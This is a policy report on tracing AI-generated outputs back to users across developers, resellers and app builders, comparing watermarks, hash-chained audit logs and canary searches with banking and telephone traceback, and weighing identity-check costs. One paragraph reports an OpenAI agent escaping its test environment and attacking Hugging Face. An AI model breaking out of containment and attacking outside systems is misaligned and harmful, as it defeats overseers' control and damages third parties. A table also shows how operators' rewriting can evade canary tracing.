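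An ID is of little use for tracing if anyone can copy it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, issuing a false one in another company's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different system. Encrypted connections and digital signatures address the first two. They suggest addressing the third by binding the ID to the output with a standard such as C2PA, but metadata is easy to lose.

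They mention chains in which one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to users, but leave these for future work. They suggest that when one AI instance creates others, each new ID should link to the original. A resale chain could work the same way. The developer would issue an ID for the request, the reseller would sign a link from that ID to the application, and the builder would sign a link to the user. Anyone who received the final ID could follow the links back. The accounts clerk would have to receive the ID first, though, and a phone call has no means of carrying it.

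Companies keep an audit trail in their own records, separate from the output. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) designed a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry breaks every later link, so an auditor can detect the change by recalculating the hashes. Companies can link their logs without showing them to one another by using shared identifiers and publishing signed pointers to entries, with a few harmless details such as the model's version.

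In a resale chain, the developer and the reseller could each log a hash of the same recording, and matching hashes would link their entries without revealing the sound. If the reseller had swapped in another model, its hash would match nothing in the developer's log. If the builder's tool mixed in music, the final file would no longer match either, because any change to a file produces a completely different hash. The builder would have to log a hash of the recording both before and after mixing.

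Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library that they describe as a proof of concept, but their paper doesn't test it between companies. A chain of hashes also doesn't ensure that anyone writes an entry. A reseller could rebuild its whole log undetected unless it had regularly given an outsider a copy of the latest hash, which Ojewale and colleagues recommend for stronger protection.

### Tracing an agent that is still running

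With a finished recording, an investigator can only examine what it contains, but with an AI agent that is still calling people, the investigator can also send it input. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose that the police or a platform's abuse team send the agent a distinctive signal, called a canary. The investigators would then ask the company that hosts the model to search a short period of its logs for the signal and return the matching accounts.

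In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in its own test. Nobody linked the two events until the investigations came together, because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic.

The simplest canary is an unusual reference code in a message. Every code the team put into its test conversations turned up in the logs, but an operator who paraphrases incoming messages would remove such codes. The team therefore also used properties of the content, such as the caller's mood or way of speaking. It tested this method on 200,000 synthetic conversations, web pages from a public archive, and an agent that attempted 15 hacking challenges. In the conversation test, the investigator secretly chose five of 30 properties, rewrote the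 messages to include them, and counted a session as a match if a detector found at least three. The web page and hacking tests required four of the five.

| Result | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sessions found | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rephrasing | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Found after the operator rewrote every property it knew might be a signal | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
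| Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

With nine signals per conversation instead of five, the targeted rewriting used to evade the search still left 84.7% of marked sessions traceable. It also more than doubled the length of the messages and dropped over a quarter of their names and numbers, which a scammer needs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

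Because of false matches, the method produces a list of suspects. If 10,000 conversations were running at the time, a 1.5% false-match rate would wrongly flag about 150 of them. If the errors were independent, repeating the test with fresh signals and keeping only accounts that matched both times would reduce the number wrongly flagged to about two.

The experiment didn't test resale, which adds a further step. Chocron and colleagues treat gateways such as OpenRouter as hosts with their own logs, but the developer's logs would show only the gateway's account. The gateway would have to run the same search, though OpenRouter has prompt logging off by default. The method also comes too late for the director's recording, because the fraudster made one file and stopped.

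### When anyone can run the model

A user who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can remove its watermarking step, and the developer receives no requests to log. A watermark trained into the weights may survive. Every copy carries the same one, though, so it can show which model produced an output but not who ran it. A developer could give each person who downloads the model a separately marked copy, but once someone shared theirs, everyone who used it would have the same mark.

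If the watermarking tool is published, Gowal and colleagues expect that attackers can easily use it to remove marks, but they are more concerned about false marks. Someone could add the watermark to a genuine photograph of a politician and then dismiss the photograph as fake. Software that guesses from the content alone whether AI made it can't replace watermarking, because in their view it usually can't establish where the content came from.

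Outputs from open-weight models remain traceable when a company hosts the model, and Chocron and colleagues' method covers them too. If the dubbing tool's builder ran an open-weight voice model on its own servers, the chain would be shorter. The builder could add a 16-bit user number to each finished recording, and nobody would need records from a reseller or a developer. Tracing through the model fails only when the fraudsters run it themselves, and the police would then have to start from the phone call or the bank transfer.

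### Which companies have to cooperate

The methods differ most in when they need each company's help. Some need it before the output exists, and others only after a victim complains.

| Method | Help needed when the output is made | Help needed to name the user afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata with a user code | Builder signs, and everyone who later handles the file keeps the record | Builder |
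| Watermark that shows only AI origin | Developer or host; for images and sound, the builder can add it instead | Developer, reseller and builder, unless the mark identifies the builder |
| Watermark with a 14-bit account number | Developer or host | Developer, reseller and builder |
| Watermark with a 39-bit layered number | Developer marks, reseller forwards the numbers, builder supplies the user's number | Developer reads the mark, builder names the user |
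| Search of the developer's stored outputs | Developer stores them | Developer, reseller and builder |
| Canary search for a live agent | Each company keeps searchable logs | Each company searches in turn |

The 39-bit number lets investigators identify the user without the reseller's help, but it is more fragile than the 14-bit one. The choice therefore depends on how often resellers can answer an inquiry correctly. In Park and colleagues' test on unedited 200-token texts, a 16-bit number, long enough to identify the account, survived 99.0% of the time and a 48-bit number 57.8%. At those rates, using the shorter number with the reseller's records would identify more users if the reseller answered correctly in more than about 58% of cases. In 400-token texts, the 48-bit number survived 92.8% of the time, which raises that threshold to about 94%.

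Nobody seems to have measured how often an output can be traced through several layers. A useful trial would send several thousand outputs through real resellers and applications, put them through phone calls, screenshots and paraphrasing, and ask investigators who don't know the sources to trace them. It should count correct names, wrong names and traces that identify nobody separately, because a wrong name does more harm than no name.

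The trial would be too small to establish a false-match rate of 5 in a billion. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, a company would need about 600 million tests with no false matches. It could run that many by testing 300 unmarked recordings against 2 million keys each, but tests on the same recording aren't fully independent, so a careful company would use many more recordings.

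## Whether the duties hold when a company in the middle fails

Even if a watermark survives editing, it may lead investigators to a reseller that has closed, kept no records or doesn't respond. If each company identifies only its direct customers, the trace ends there. If the developer is responsible for identifying users, the trace continues only if the developer can find out who used the reseller's account. Banks and telephone carriers have worked through intermediaries for much longer than AI companies have, and some of those intermediaries have failed.

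### Habib Bank and its customer's customers

Habib Bank, a large Pakistani bank, had a New York branch that handled dollar payments. Its head office kept an account for Al Rajhi, the largest private bank in Saudi Arabia, and almost a quarter of the New York branch's transactions were with Al Rajhi. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Al Rajhi also used the account to clear payments for its own affiliates, including branches in Malaysia and Jordan. A payment from a customer of the Jordanian branch therefore went through three offices before it reached New York.

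FATF calls this nesting and expects a correspondent bank to know about it. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervised the branch, examined it in 2016. According to the Pakistani news site ProPakistani, the department found that Habib had not adequately identified the Al Rajhi customers who might be moving money through the account, and that at least 13,000 transactions may have left out information. Staff had also cleared 855 alerts in batches without reviewing them or giving a reason, according to Clifford Chance's *Habib Bank to Pay $225M Fine and Close Its New York Branch* (2017).

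The Department of Financial Services fined Habib Bank $225 million in September 2017, and the bank agreed to surrender its New York licence (The Asian Banker, *Department of Financial Services fines Habib Bank and its New York branch*). The department also widened an independent review of the bank's operations.

The department fined Habib, the bank that let the payments into New York, because it had no power over a branch in Jordan. This is how the chain view is supposed to work, with each company answering for the customers it lets in. But it worked slowly. The department ordered Habib to repair its controls in 2015, and its New York branch kept its licence for about two more years. It also worked only because an examiner could enter the bank and read its files, and nobody has that power over the file a developer keeps on its reseller.

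### Synapse and the missing ledger

Synapse was an American company that connected financial apps to banks. The apps showed each customer a personal balance, but most of the money was in pooled accounts at four banks. Synapse kept the ledger that recorded whose money it was. The company went bankrupt in April 2024.

Jelena McWilliams became the trustee in Synapse's bankruptcy on 24 May 2024 and soon heard that some banks had lost access to Synapse's systems. About 85,000 customers of one app, Yotta, reported that they couldn't get into their accounts, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. McWilliams found that customers were owed $265 million, while the banks held roughly $180 million.

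PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report* explains why the banks couldn't work out the balances themselves. Synapse had spread individual customers' money over several banks, its records did not match the actual payments, and it had moved large sums between banks without allocating them to particular customers or apps.

McWilliams, the Synapse bankruptcy trustee, reported that by December 2024 the banks had returned over $191 million, or 87% of the $219 million they were by then thought to have held in May. But a gap of $65 million to $95 million remained between the money and the ledger balances. McWilliams had no budget to find the cause and asked the court to liquidate the company or dismiss the case, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*.

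In September 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, proposed that banks keep a record of each person's share of such pooled accounts and reconcile it every day, even if another company runs the ledger.

The apps still knew their customers and the banks still had most of the money, but there was no longer a reliable link between the two. An AI supply chain could fail in the same way. Even if the dubbing tool had checked 40,000 passports and the developer had kept a record of every recording, nobody could connect a recording to the tool if the reseller's list of customers disappeared.

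### How carriers sign and trace telephone calls

A caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen. To make this harder, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, has required carriers to sign calls on their internet-based networks since 30 June 2021. Under this system, called STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed statement of how much it knows about the caller, and the statement travels with the call to the recipient's carrier.

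| Attestation level | Carrier can identify its customer | Carrier has verified the customer's link to the number |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No, for example because the call came from abroad | No |

The recipient's carrier can use the level, among other things, to decide whether to block a call or label it as suspicious.

Traceback is a separate process for finding where a call came from. The Industry Traceback Group, led by the trade association USTelecom, asks the recipient's carrier which company handed it the call. That company names the one before it, and so on until the group reaches the caller or a company fails to answer. The process depends only on each carrier knowing which company handed it the call, so it can work even if the signature is false.

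### The fake Biden calls and Lingo Telecom

The New Hampshire robocall tested both systems. On 21 January 2024, 9,581 calls went out with a clone of President Biden's voice. The number on voters' screens belonged to the household of a local political operative who had nothing to do with the calls. According to the FCC's *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), a notice proposing a penalty, Steve Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the services and equipment of Life Corp., which in turn used the carrier Lingo Telecom to put the calls onto the network.

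Lingo carried 3,978 of the calls and signed every one at level A, the highest level of assurance. The consent decree that ended the case, which the FCC (2024) published under the same title, explains why. Life Corp. had certified that it would identify its customers and had verified their right to the numbers they used. It had been a customer for 16 years, and Lingo had researched it in the past. Lingo did nothing more to check whether Life Corp.'s customers could use this number, so its signatures rested on a promise from a company two steps away from Kramer.

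The trace worked even though the signature was wrong. The Industry Traceback Group had answered the FCC's subpoena by 31 January, ten days after the calls. Lingo named Life Corp. as the company that had sent it the calls, and on 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal traffic. The telephone chain led to Kramer himself, not just to Carpenter, the magician he had paid to make the recording.

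The FCC first proposed a penalty of $2 million. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million and admitted the facts about how it had signed the calls. Under the compliance plan that Mintz (2024), a law firm, summarises, Lingo agreed to:

- verify the identity and line of business of each customer and each carrier that sends it calls, using independent records
- sign at level A only if it supplied the caller's number itself
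- accept calls only from carriers that have strong measures against robocalls and answer traceback requests
- file compliance reports until August 2027

An AI developer could put almost the same terms in a contract with a reseller. The developer would ask for evidence of the reseller's customer checks instead of a signed promise, and would stop serving a reseller that doesn't answer questions.

### Traceback since the Lingo case

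In a filing described by Mintz (2025), the Industry Traceback Group said it had completed more than 25,000 traces by mid-2025. Industry Traceback Group (2025) gives detailed figures for the previous two years.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Carriers identified | 699 | 714 |
| Carriers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Average handovers per trace | 5.9 | 4.9 |
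| Completed traces that ended with the caller warned or cut off | 84% | 69% |

A chain of five companies, longer than the one from the developer to the dubbing tool, can therefore be traceable, but only if each company answers requests very reliably. If each answers 98% of requests, tracing through all five produces a name about 90% of the time. If each answers 90%, tracing produces a name only 59% of the time with five companies and 73% with three.

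The group has found companies evading traces by impersonating real carriers, sometimes with lookalike domain names. It has also found more carriers saying they can't find the call on their network. It now holds the carrier that named the impostor or uncooperative company responsible, which gives carriers a reason to know who they are dealing with. In about 7% of completed traces, carriers said that someone had broken into a customer's account and used it to make the calls. An AI reseller could also blame a hacked customer account, truthfully or not.

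Traces are better at stopping calls than at punishing callers. Commsrisk, a website that covers the telecoms industry, points out that the FCC referred only one robocall crime to federal prosecutors in 2024.

Signatures have done worse than traceback. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites an estimate that 48% of illegal calls carry the A level. When the American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare providers, more than half carried an A or a B. The body that issues signing credentials told the FCC that it had never permanently withdrawn one on its own initiative, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. A system that relies on companies to vouch for their customers needs someone who will act when they vouch falsely.

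The FCC blames part of this on a "knowledge gap" that closely resembles the AI developer's problem. When a caller buys service from a reseller, the carrier that signs the call usually knows only the reseller, and there may be several resellers in a row. The FCC proposes that the company serving the caller directly decide the level. In an AI chain, that company would be the application builder.

### Which rules changed in 2025 and 2026

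The FCC's strongest tool is a public register, the Robocall Mitigation Database. Every carrier, including resellers without their own network, must file in it, and carriers may accept calls only from companies on the list. Removing a company from the register therefore cuts it off from the American network. The register has over 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

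In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 companies that had appeared in traces, then more than 1,200 others with deficient filings. It removed 14 more on 2 September 2026 (FCC, 2026). In November it blocked eight companies for ignoring traceback requests, which carriers must answer within 24 hours. Other carriers had two days to stop taking calls from those eight, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*.

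The FCC can remove a company quickly only once it decides to use that power. It warned the company Belthrough about suspected illegal calls in September 2025 and made an initial finding in February 2026, but did not order its removal until March, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). Belthrough kept transmitting suspected scam calls in the meantime.

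In December 2025 the FCC also adopted rules requiring internet-telephony companies that obtain telephone numbers directly to certify that they comply with its robocall, public safety and national security rules (FCC, 2025). Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that in November 2026 the FCC added further national security certifications and stricter authorisation for these companies.

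Three larger changes are still proposals. In April 2026 the FCC proposed that carriers collect and verify a customer's details before activating service, check them again if something looks suspicious, and keep the records for four years after the customer leaves, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive "know your customer" obligations for originating providers* (2026). The base penalty would be $2,500 per call, according to Mondaq's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in the Expanded Know Your Customer Rulemaking Proceeding* (2026). At that rate, the 3,978 calls that Lingo carried could have cost it almost $10 million instead of $1 million.

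The May proposal would require a carrier to find out who owns any company that sends it calls, verify that information independently, monitor the company's traffic, and drop the company if it is a likely source of illegal calls. The July proposal would make it harder for removed companies to get back into the register.

The FCC wants these checks on carriers to be stricter than the checks on callers because there are far fewer registered carriers (10,872) than telephone connections (471 million). The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical reseller, with its 300 applications and their 2 million users.

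### What unofficial AI resellers actually sell

Telephone carriers that sign false statements at least put their names to them, but an unofficial AI reseller may not have given anyone a real name, as Zhang and colleagues' figures on such sellers' identities showed. When resale is unauthorised, the developer sees the reseller's account but not the user's.

The audit by the German research institute CISPA also tested whether the sellers told the truth about their product. The researchers started with 92 projects from two AI conferences, all using commercial language models, and found that 21 relied on at least one unofficial service. They then traced those services through other public code, which led them to 17 sellers and 187 academic papers. They left out official cloud hosts and gateways that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter, so the results don't apply to them.

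Between September and December 2025, the team tested three of the 17 services in depth, chosen partly for their popularity. Each claimed to offer the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, giving 24 combinations of service and model. In the main test, a form of fingerprinting, the researchers sent each service a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models.

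In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one on sale. In three more, the model matched but its answers differed unusually from the official version's. The researchers had also tested the method on six services they had set up, three of them honest. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. At a 3% false-flag rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false flag on average.

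In seven of the 11 cases, the closest match came from the advertised model's developer, so an investigator tracing an output would at least contact the right company. In the other four, it came from a different developer. Two sellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. One seller's "GPT-4o mini" resembled a model from Alibaba, and its "DeepSeek-Chat" resembled one from Google. An investigator who believed the builder's account of its supplier would have gone to the wrong developer in one case out of six.

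All four matches were to open-weight models, so the sellers may have run the models on their own servers. In that case, only the seller could link an output to a customer.

A matching fingerprint doesn't prove much either. All three sellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test, but they answered only about 37% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

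The researchers found no link between price and loss of accuracy, and one seller charged the full official price for the "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B. Wu and colleagues, however, found more deviations among resellers that undercut the official price. The two results may not conflict, since the first study compared 24 cases from three sellers and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The audit also can't show that the other 14 sellers behave the same way, and a fingerprint is strong evidence of a substitution but not proof.

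### The safeguards that AI resale lacks

Habib and Lingo both failed to check what their customers were passing on, and in both cases a regulator could discover this and penalize them. AI resale has few of the arrangements that let the regulators do this.

| Safeguard | Correspondent banking | American telephone network | AI resale in the US and EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Licence and supervision | Filing in a public register | No check |
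| Time to answer about one transaction | "Promptly", under FATF's guidance | 24 hours | Whatever the contract provides |
| Cost to a company that serves a careless neighbour | Fines, as for Habib | Penalties, as for Lingo | None specific to tracing |
| Power to cut a company off | Supervisor can end its access | FCC can order all carriers to block it | Each developer can close its own accounts |

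China registers AI applications, but its rules don't mention resellers.

A register is probably the easiest of these to copy. Filing in the FCC's database is much easier than getting a banking licence, and the regulator can still remove a company from it. If developers could sell only to registered resellers, the owner of a closed account could no longer just open another with a different developer. Undisclosed resale would remain a problem, just as impostors have appeared in the telephone network despite the FCC's register.

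The FCC can cut off a foreign company's calls because every call to an American voter has to arrive through an American carrier. A fake recording can reach its victim by any route, so regulators would have to act where the request enters the developer's or cloud host's servers. If the reseller runs an open-weight model itself, regulators would have to order the company renting it the servers to cut it off.

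A deadline would be simple to write into law. If the developer, the reseller and the dubbing tool's maker each had 24 hours to respond, they could identify the user within three days, rather than the nine days they would have if each got the 72 hours the EU allows domain-name resellers. But deadlines help only if companies are penalized for missing them. The eight carriers that ignored traceback requests lost their access to the network, while an AI reseller that ignores a victim's letter today usually faces no penalty.

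Penalties are harder to get right for a company next to the one that fails. If a developer had to pay whenever a reseller couldn't name its customer, it would check resellers properly, but it might also drop the small ones, as banks have cut back on correspondent accounts. The Lingo settlement suggests a narrower rule, under which the developer would pay if it had relied on the reseller's word, but not if it had obtained independent evidence that later proved false.

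None of these measures recovers a list that no longer exists. A penalty doesn't deter a company that is already bankrupt, and licensing didn't prevent the failure at Synapse, whose partners were all licensed banks. The 39-bit watermark carries a number for each layer, but once a reseller has closed, its number for an application, say 217, is useful only if someone else knows which application it refers to. The reseller could deposit an encrypted copy of its customer list with an independent company every day, to be opened only on a court's order or if the reseller closes. The list has 300 lines, so storing it would cost almost nothing, and the developer would not see its competitor's customers. Someone would still have to check occasionally that the entries were true, because Synapse also had a ledger, and it failed when people needed it.

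## What identity checks cost users and small companies

For outputs to remain traceable after a reseller fails, companies have to keep more records about more people. Critics object to this whether the law puts the duty on developers, resellers or application builders. Moving the duty changes which company stores the passport scans, but the dubbing tool's honest users still have to provide them.

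Some people will avoid a service rather than give their names, and thieves may steal the identity records a company stores. The checks may also cost more than a small company can afford. Other industries and countries have experienced each of these problems, but none of that experience comes from AI services.

### South Korea's real-name law

In July 2007, after years of growing anger about online abuse, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) describes one case in which a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, and strangers identified her from a photograph within days.

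The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2012), the decision that ended the law, explains how the law worked. At first the law covered news sites with at least 200,000 daily users and portals and video sites with at least 300,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Most sites had a credit agency check the user's name against their resident registration number, a national identification number. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site had to keep the verification data until six months after the post came down, so it might keep the data forever if nobody deleted the post.

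Google refused to take part in South Korea's real-name system. It switched off uploads and comments on its Korean YouTube site, but users got around this by changing their country setting, according to Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. Korean companies complained that the real-name law put them at a disadvantage.

Studies disagree about whether the law reduced abuse. Cho and Kim counted swear words on a political forum where people wrote under nicknames. The share of posts containing them fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after. Over the same months of 2006, without the law, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share barely changed in 2007.

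The effect looks real, but Cho and Kim mention that most large sites had verified their users at sign-up before the law required it, so existing subscribers didn't have to do anything new. If the law made people on the nickname forum more polite, it may have done so by reminding them that the site already had their names.

Other results are weaker. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010) found that abuse on a popular community site fell in replies but not in the posts that started discussions, and that people wrote less overall. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) found that compulsory verification increased abusive comments on political news, while a voluntary approach reduced them. The Korean regulator's study found a 0.9% fall in malicious comments, according to Poynter (2012).

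The best evidence for verification comes from two Chinese investment platforms that introduced it at different times. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* reports that information quality improved on the platform that started first, compared with the other. False investment tips are closer to fraud than swearing is, because the people who spread them may be planning to profit. But none of these studies measured crime. Someone who swears in anger may stop when they remember that the site has their name, but a fraudster has time to find another person's name to use.

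### Why the Korean court struck the law down

The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law on 23 August 2012. It accepted that the government's aim was legitimate and that verification could serve it, but objected mainly that less intrusive methods were available. The police could often find an offender through a network address, and sites could remove illegal posts. An offender who evaded tracing by using another person's computer could also evade verification by using another person's registration number.

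The Constitutional Court of Korea also found that the law discouraged lawful speech, because people unsure of what was illegal would rather not post. Foreigners, who had no registration number, often couldn't post. Users were moving to foreign websites and to social networks, which the law didn't cover. The Court saw no significant fall in abuse to offset these harms, and it objected that the law treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers for the convenience of investigators.

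The ruling doesn't forbid every real-name rule. Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that in December 2022 the same court voted five to four to uphold a requirement to verify people who post on public institutions' message boards.

American law protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court held that the state could not require authors to sign such leaflets and could pursue fraud directly instead. An identity check is less intrusive than Ohio's rule because only the company learns the name. The *McIntyre* argument is therefore strongest against a law that makes everyone show an ID before making, say, a satirical video of a politician, and much weaker against checks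 on people who clone a private person's voice.

People who criticise the powerful have practical reasons to worry about identity checks even if a company keeps their names private. Park Dae-sung, a South Korean blogger, was arrested after criticising the government's economic policy under the name Minerva. Prosecutors sought up to five years in prison, but a court acquitted him in April 2009.

### Stolen identity documents

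In July 2011, while the real-name law was in force, hackers stole the personal information of about 35 million users of the Korean sites Nate and Cyworld, AP's *SKorea* (2011) reported. The country had about 49 million people. The stolen data included names, passwords and registration numbers, although Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that the company had reportedly encrypted some of it. The blog says the real-name law made the breach worse, which may overstate the law's role because large sites were collecting registration numbers before 2007. But the law would have stopped a site from deleting those numbers. Within weeks of the breach, the government reaffirmed its plan to abolish the real-name requirement.

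Recent breaches have involved images of identity documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that someone had broken into the systems of 5CA, an outside company that handled its customer support. Discord estimated in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the intruder may have seen the government ID photos of about 70,000 users. 5CA had the photos because it reviewed appeals from people Discord had judged to be too young, few of whom would have known that 5CA existed.

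A much larger case followed in September 2026, when a criminal marketplace offered scans of 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. The journalist Brian Krebs traced them to IDScan, which checks documents for other businesses. The company confirmed a breach but did not say how many people were affected (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). Its customers include banks and gun shops, so many of the scans probably came from shop counters rather than online checks.

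Such thefts also weaken identity checks, because a fraudster who buys a scan can present someone else's licence. Asking for a live selfie makes this harder, but it also gives the company doing the check a picture of the user's face.

AI companies have also begun to use outside suppliers for identity checks. Anthropic asks for an ID, and sometimes a selfie, in a few situations. A company called Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Persona was also among the suppliers under scrutiny in a Fortune (2026) article on Discord's identity checks. A specialist can probably protect documents better than a team of two programmers can, but it holds documents from many services, so a single breach exposes more people. The US Government Accountability Office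 (GAO) has warned about this concentration, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, which also reports that Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age-check bill in April 2026 over similar privacy concerns.

### What banks' checks have cost

Banks have the longest experience of compulsory checks, and they have sometimes responded by dropping whole groups of customers. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms. One of them, Dahabshiil, which carried money from Somalis abroad to their families, had to go to the High Court in London for a temporary injunction to keep its account. In a 2018 report, the GAO estimated that about 80% of American banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered high-risk.

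A bank can close a small firm's account without suspecting the firm of anything. If the bank earns £1,000 a year from the firm and spends £2,000 checking it, closing the account is cheaper. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, conclude that effective controls, civil liberties and access to banking eventually conflict, but think governments could improve all three before that point.

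Whether the checks stop enough crime to justify their cost is disputed. Judge and Kashyap cite a survey that put financial institutions' worldwide spending on financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020. They also cite a United Nations estimate that authorities capture about 0.2% of criminal money, and a Europol estimate of 1.1%. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, finds that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs companies more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

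Critics doubt these estimates. Levi, Reuter and Halliday argue in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* that nobody has a credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, so any percentage of it is largely a guess. Seizures are also a poor measure of success, because the authorities would seize nothing if the controls deterred every launderer. The blog Moneyness (2023) adds that controls make crime less profitable by forcing criminals to use expensive methods, such as smuggling cash, even if the police never find the money.

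Judge and Kashyap describe a survey of six American agencies in which 72% of staff had used banks' reports in existing investigations. That shows the reports are useful but not that they are worth $274 billion, and identity checks account for only part of that sum. The Basel Institute on Governance (2024) calculates from FATF's country reviews that the world's anti-money-laundering controls are 28% effective, down from 30% in 2021.

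For AI, the dispute mainly shows the need to choose carefully what to count. Counting the fraudsters whom identity checks help to catch would leave out those who gave up, and counting the passports collected would measure neither group.

### A company of two

These costs would be harder for the dubbing tool's owners to absorb than for a bank. Suppose an outside company charges them €1 per check, or €40,000 for all 40,000 users. If one check in 20 fails because of a blurred photo or a mismatched name, and each failure takes ten minutes to sort out, they have 2,000 cases and about 330 hours of work. That would take one of them, half the company's staff, about eight weeks of full-time work.

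Other costs hardly depend on how many users a company has. If legal advice, written procedures and secure storage cost €50,000, a tool with 40,000 users pays €1.25 per user, while a service with 4 million users pays just over one cent. Customers may also be more willing to send a passport to a company they have heard of. A rule meant to make the whole market traceable could therefore move users from small builders to the developers' own products.

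If ten of the 40,000 users each year are fraudsters, the €40,000 in fees comes to €4,000 for each fraudster identified, or €8,000 if half of them use a stolen or borrowed identity. That might be reasonable for a voice tool if a typical fraud costs the victim €50,000, but it would hardly be reasonable for a tool that summarises meeting notes.

Small-company owners are also customers who have to pass checks themselves. Singh (2025) reported in Business Standard that when OpenAI introduced its checks in 2025, an ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organisation. The ID must come from a supported country, and staff cannot manually override a result. At present, a builder that fails the check keeps its existing access, but if the law made verification a condition of all access, failing could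 close the business. Even a builder that passed could lose its account if its supplier dropped small customers, as Barclays did.

### Checking fewer people

Supporters of identification can answer much of this by proposing that only users of risky functions have to show an ID. If one user in ten clones a real person's voice, the dubbing tool checks 4,000 people instead of 40,000, and the fees fall to €400 for each fraudster identified. The user who cloned the director's voice would be among the 4,000, so the builder would still have that user's name.

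Volume thresholds work poorly against voice fraud. A rule that applied after 100 recordings would miss a fraudster who needs only one, though it might catch someone flooding a country with fake calls. Customers also learn to stay below a limit. Judge and Kashyap describe how Americans split up cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold, until Congress banned the practice. Congress has not raised that threshold since 1970, so inflation has made the law cover far more transactions than it originally did.

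A threshold based on company size would exempt the dubbing tool, whose 40,000 users are well below South Korea's cutoff of 100,000 a day. But exempting small builders would give fraudsters a reason to choose their tools, so a lower-cost check would be better than none for the few functions that are dangerous.

### Keeping the name away from the builder

Another reply is to let a third party do the check and tell the builder only what it needs to know. In a digital version, a government or bank issues a signed credential to the user's phone. The phone shows the builder a single fact, such as that the user is over 18, and the builder verifies the signature without seeing a name or a document. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) treats the IDScan breach as an argument for such credentials. OpenAI and Anthropic don't yet accept mobile driving licences, the most obvious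 form of these credentials, and require the physical document.

Checks that confirm a fact about users without revealing their names work well for age limits but create a problem for tracing. If the builder learns only that a user is a real person, the police can find the account but not who owns it, so somebody has to be able to link the account to a name.

Pseudonymous identifiers solve this by dividing the information between the verifier and the builder. The verifier checks the user's passport, issues a random code and keeps the code with the name. The builder receives only the code and stores it with the recordings. After the fraud, the police get the code from the builder and take it to the verifier with a lawful order, like those courts already issue to internet companies. A thief who broke into only one company's systems would get either names or recordings, but not both. Each service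 should receive a different code for the same person, so that companies can't combine their records to follow someone from one service to another. The builder should also keep the code in its records rather than in the file's mark, because the European Commission doesn't want marks to carry information about creators.

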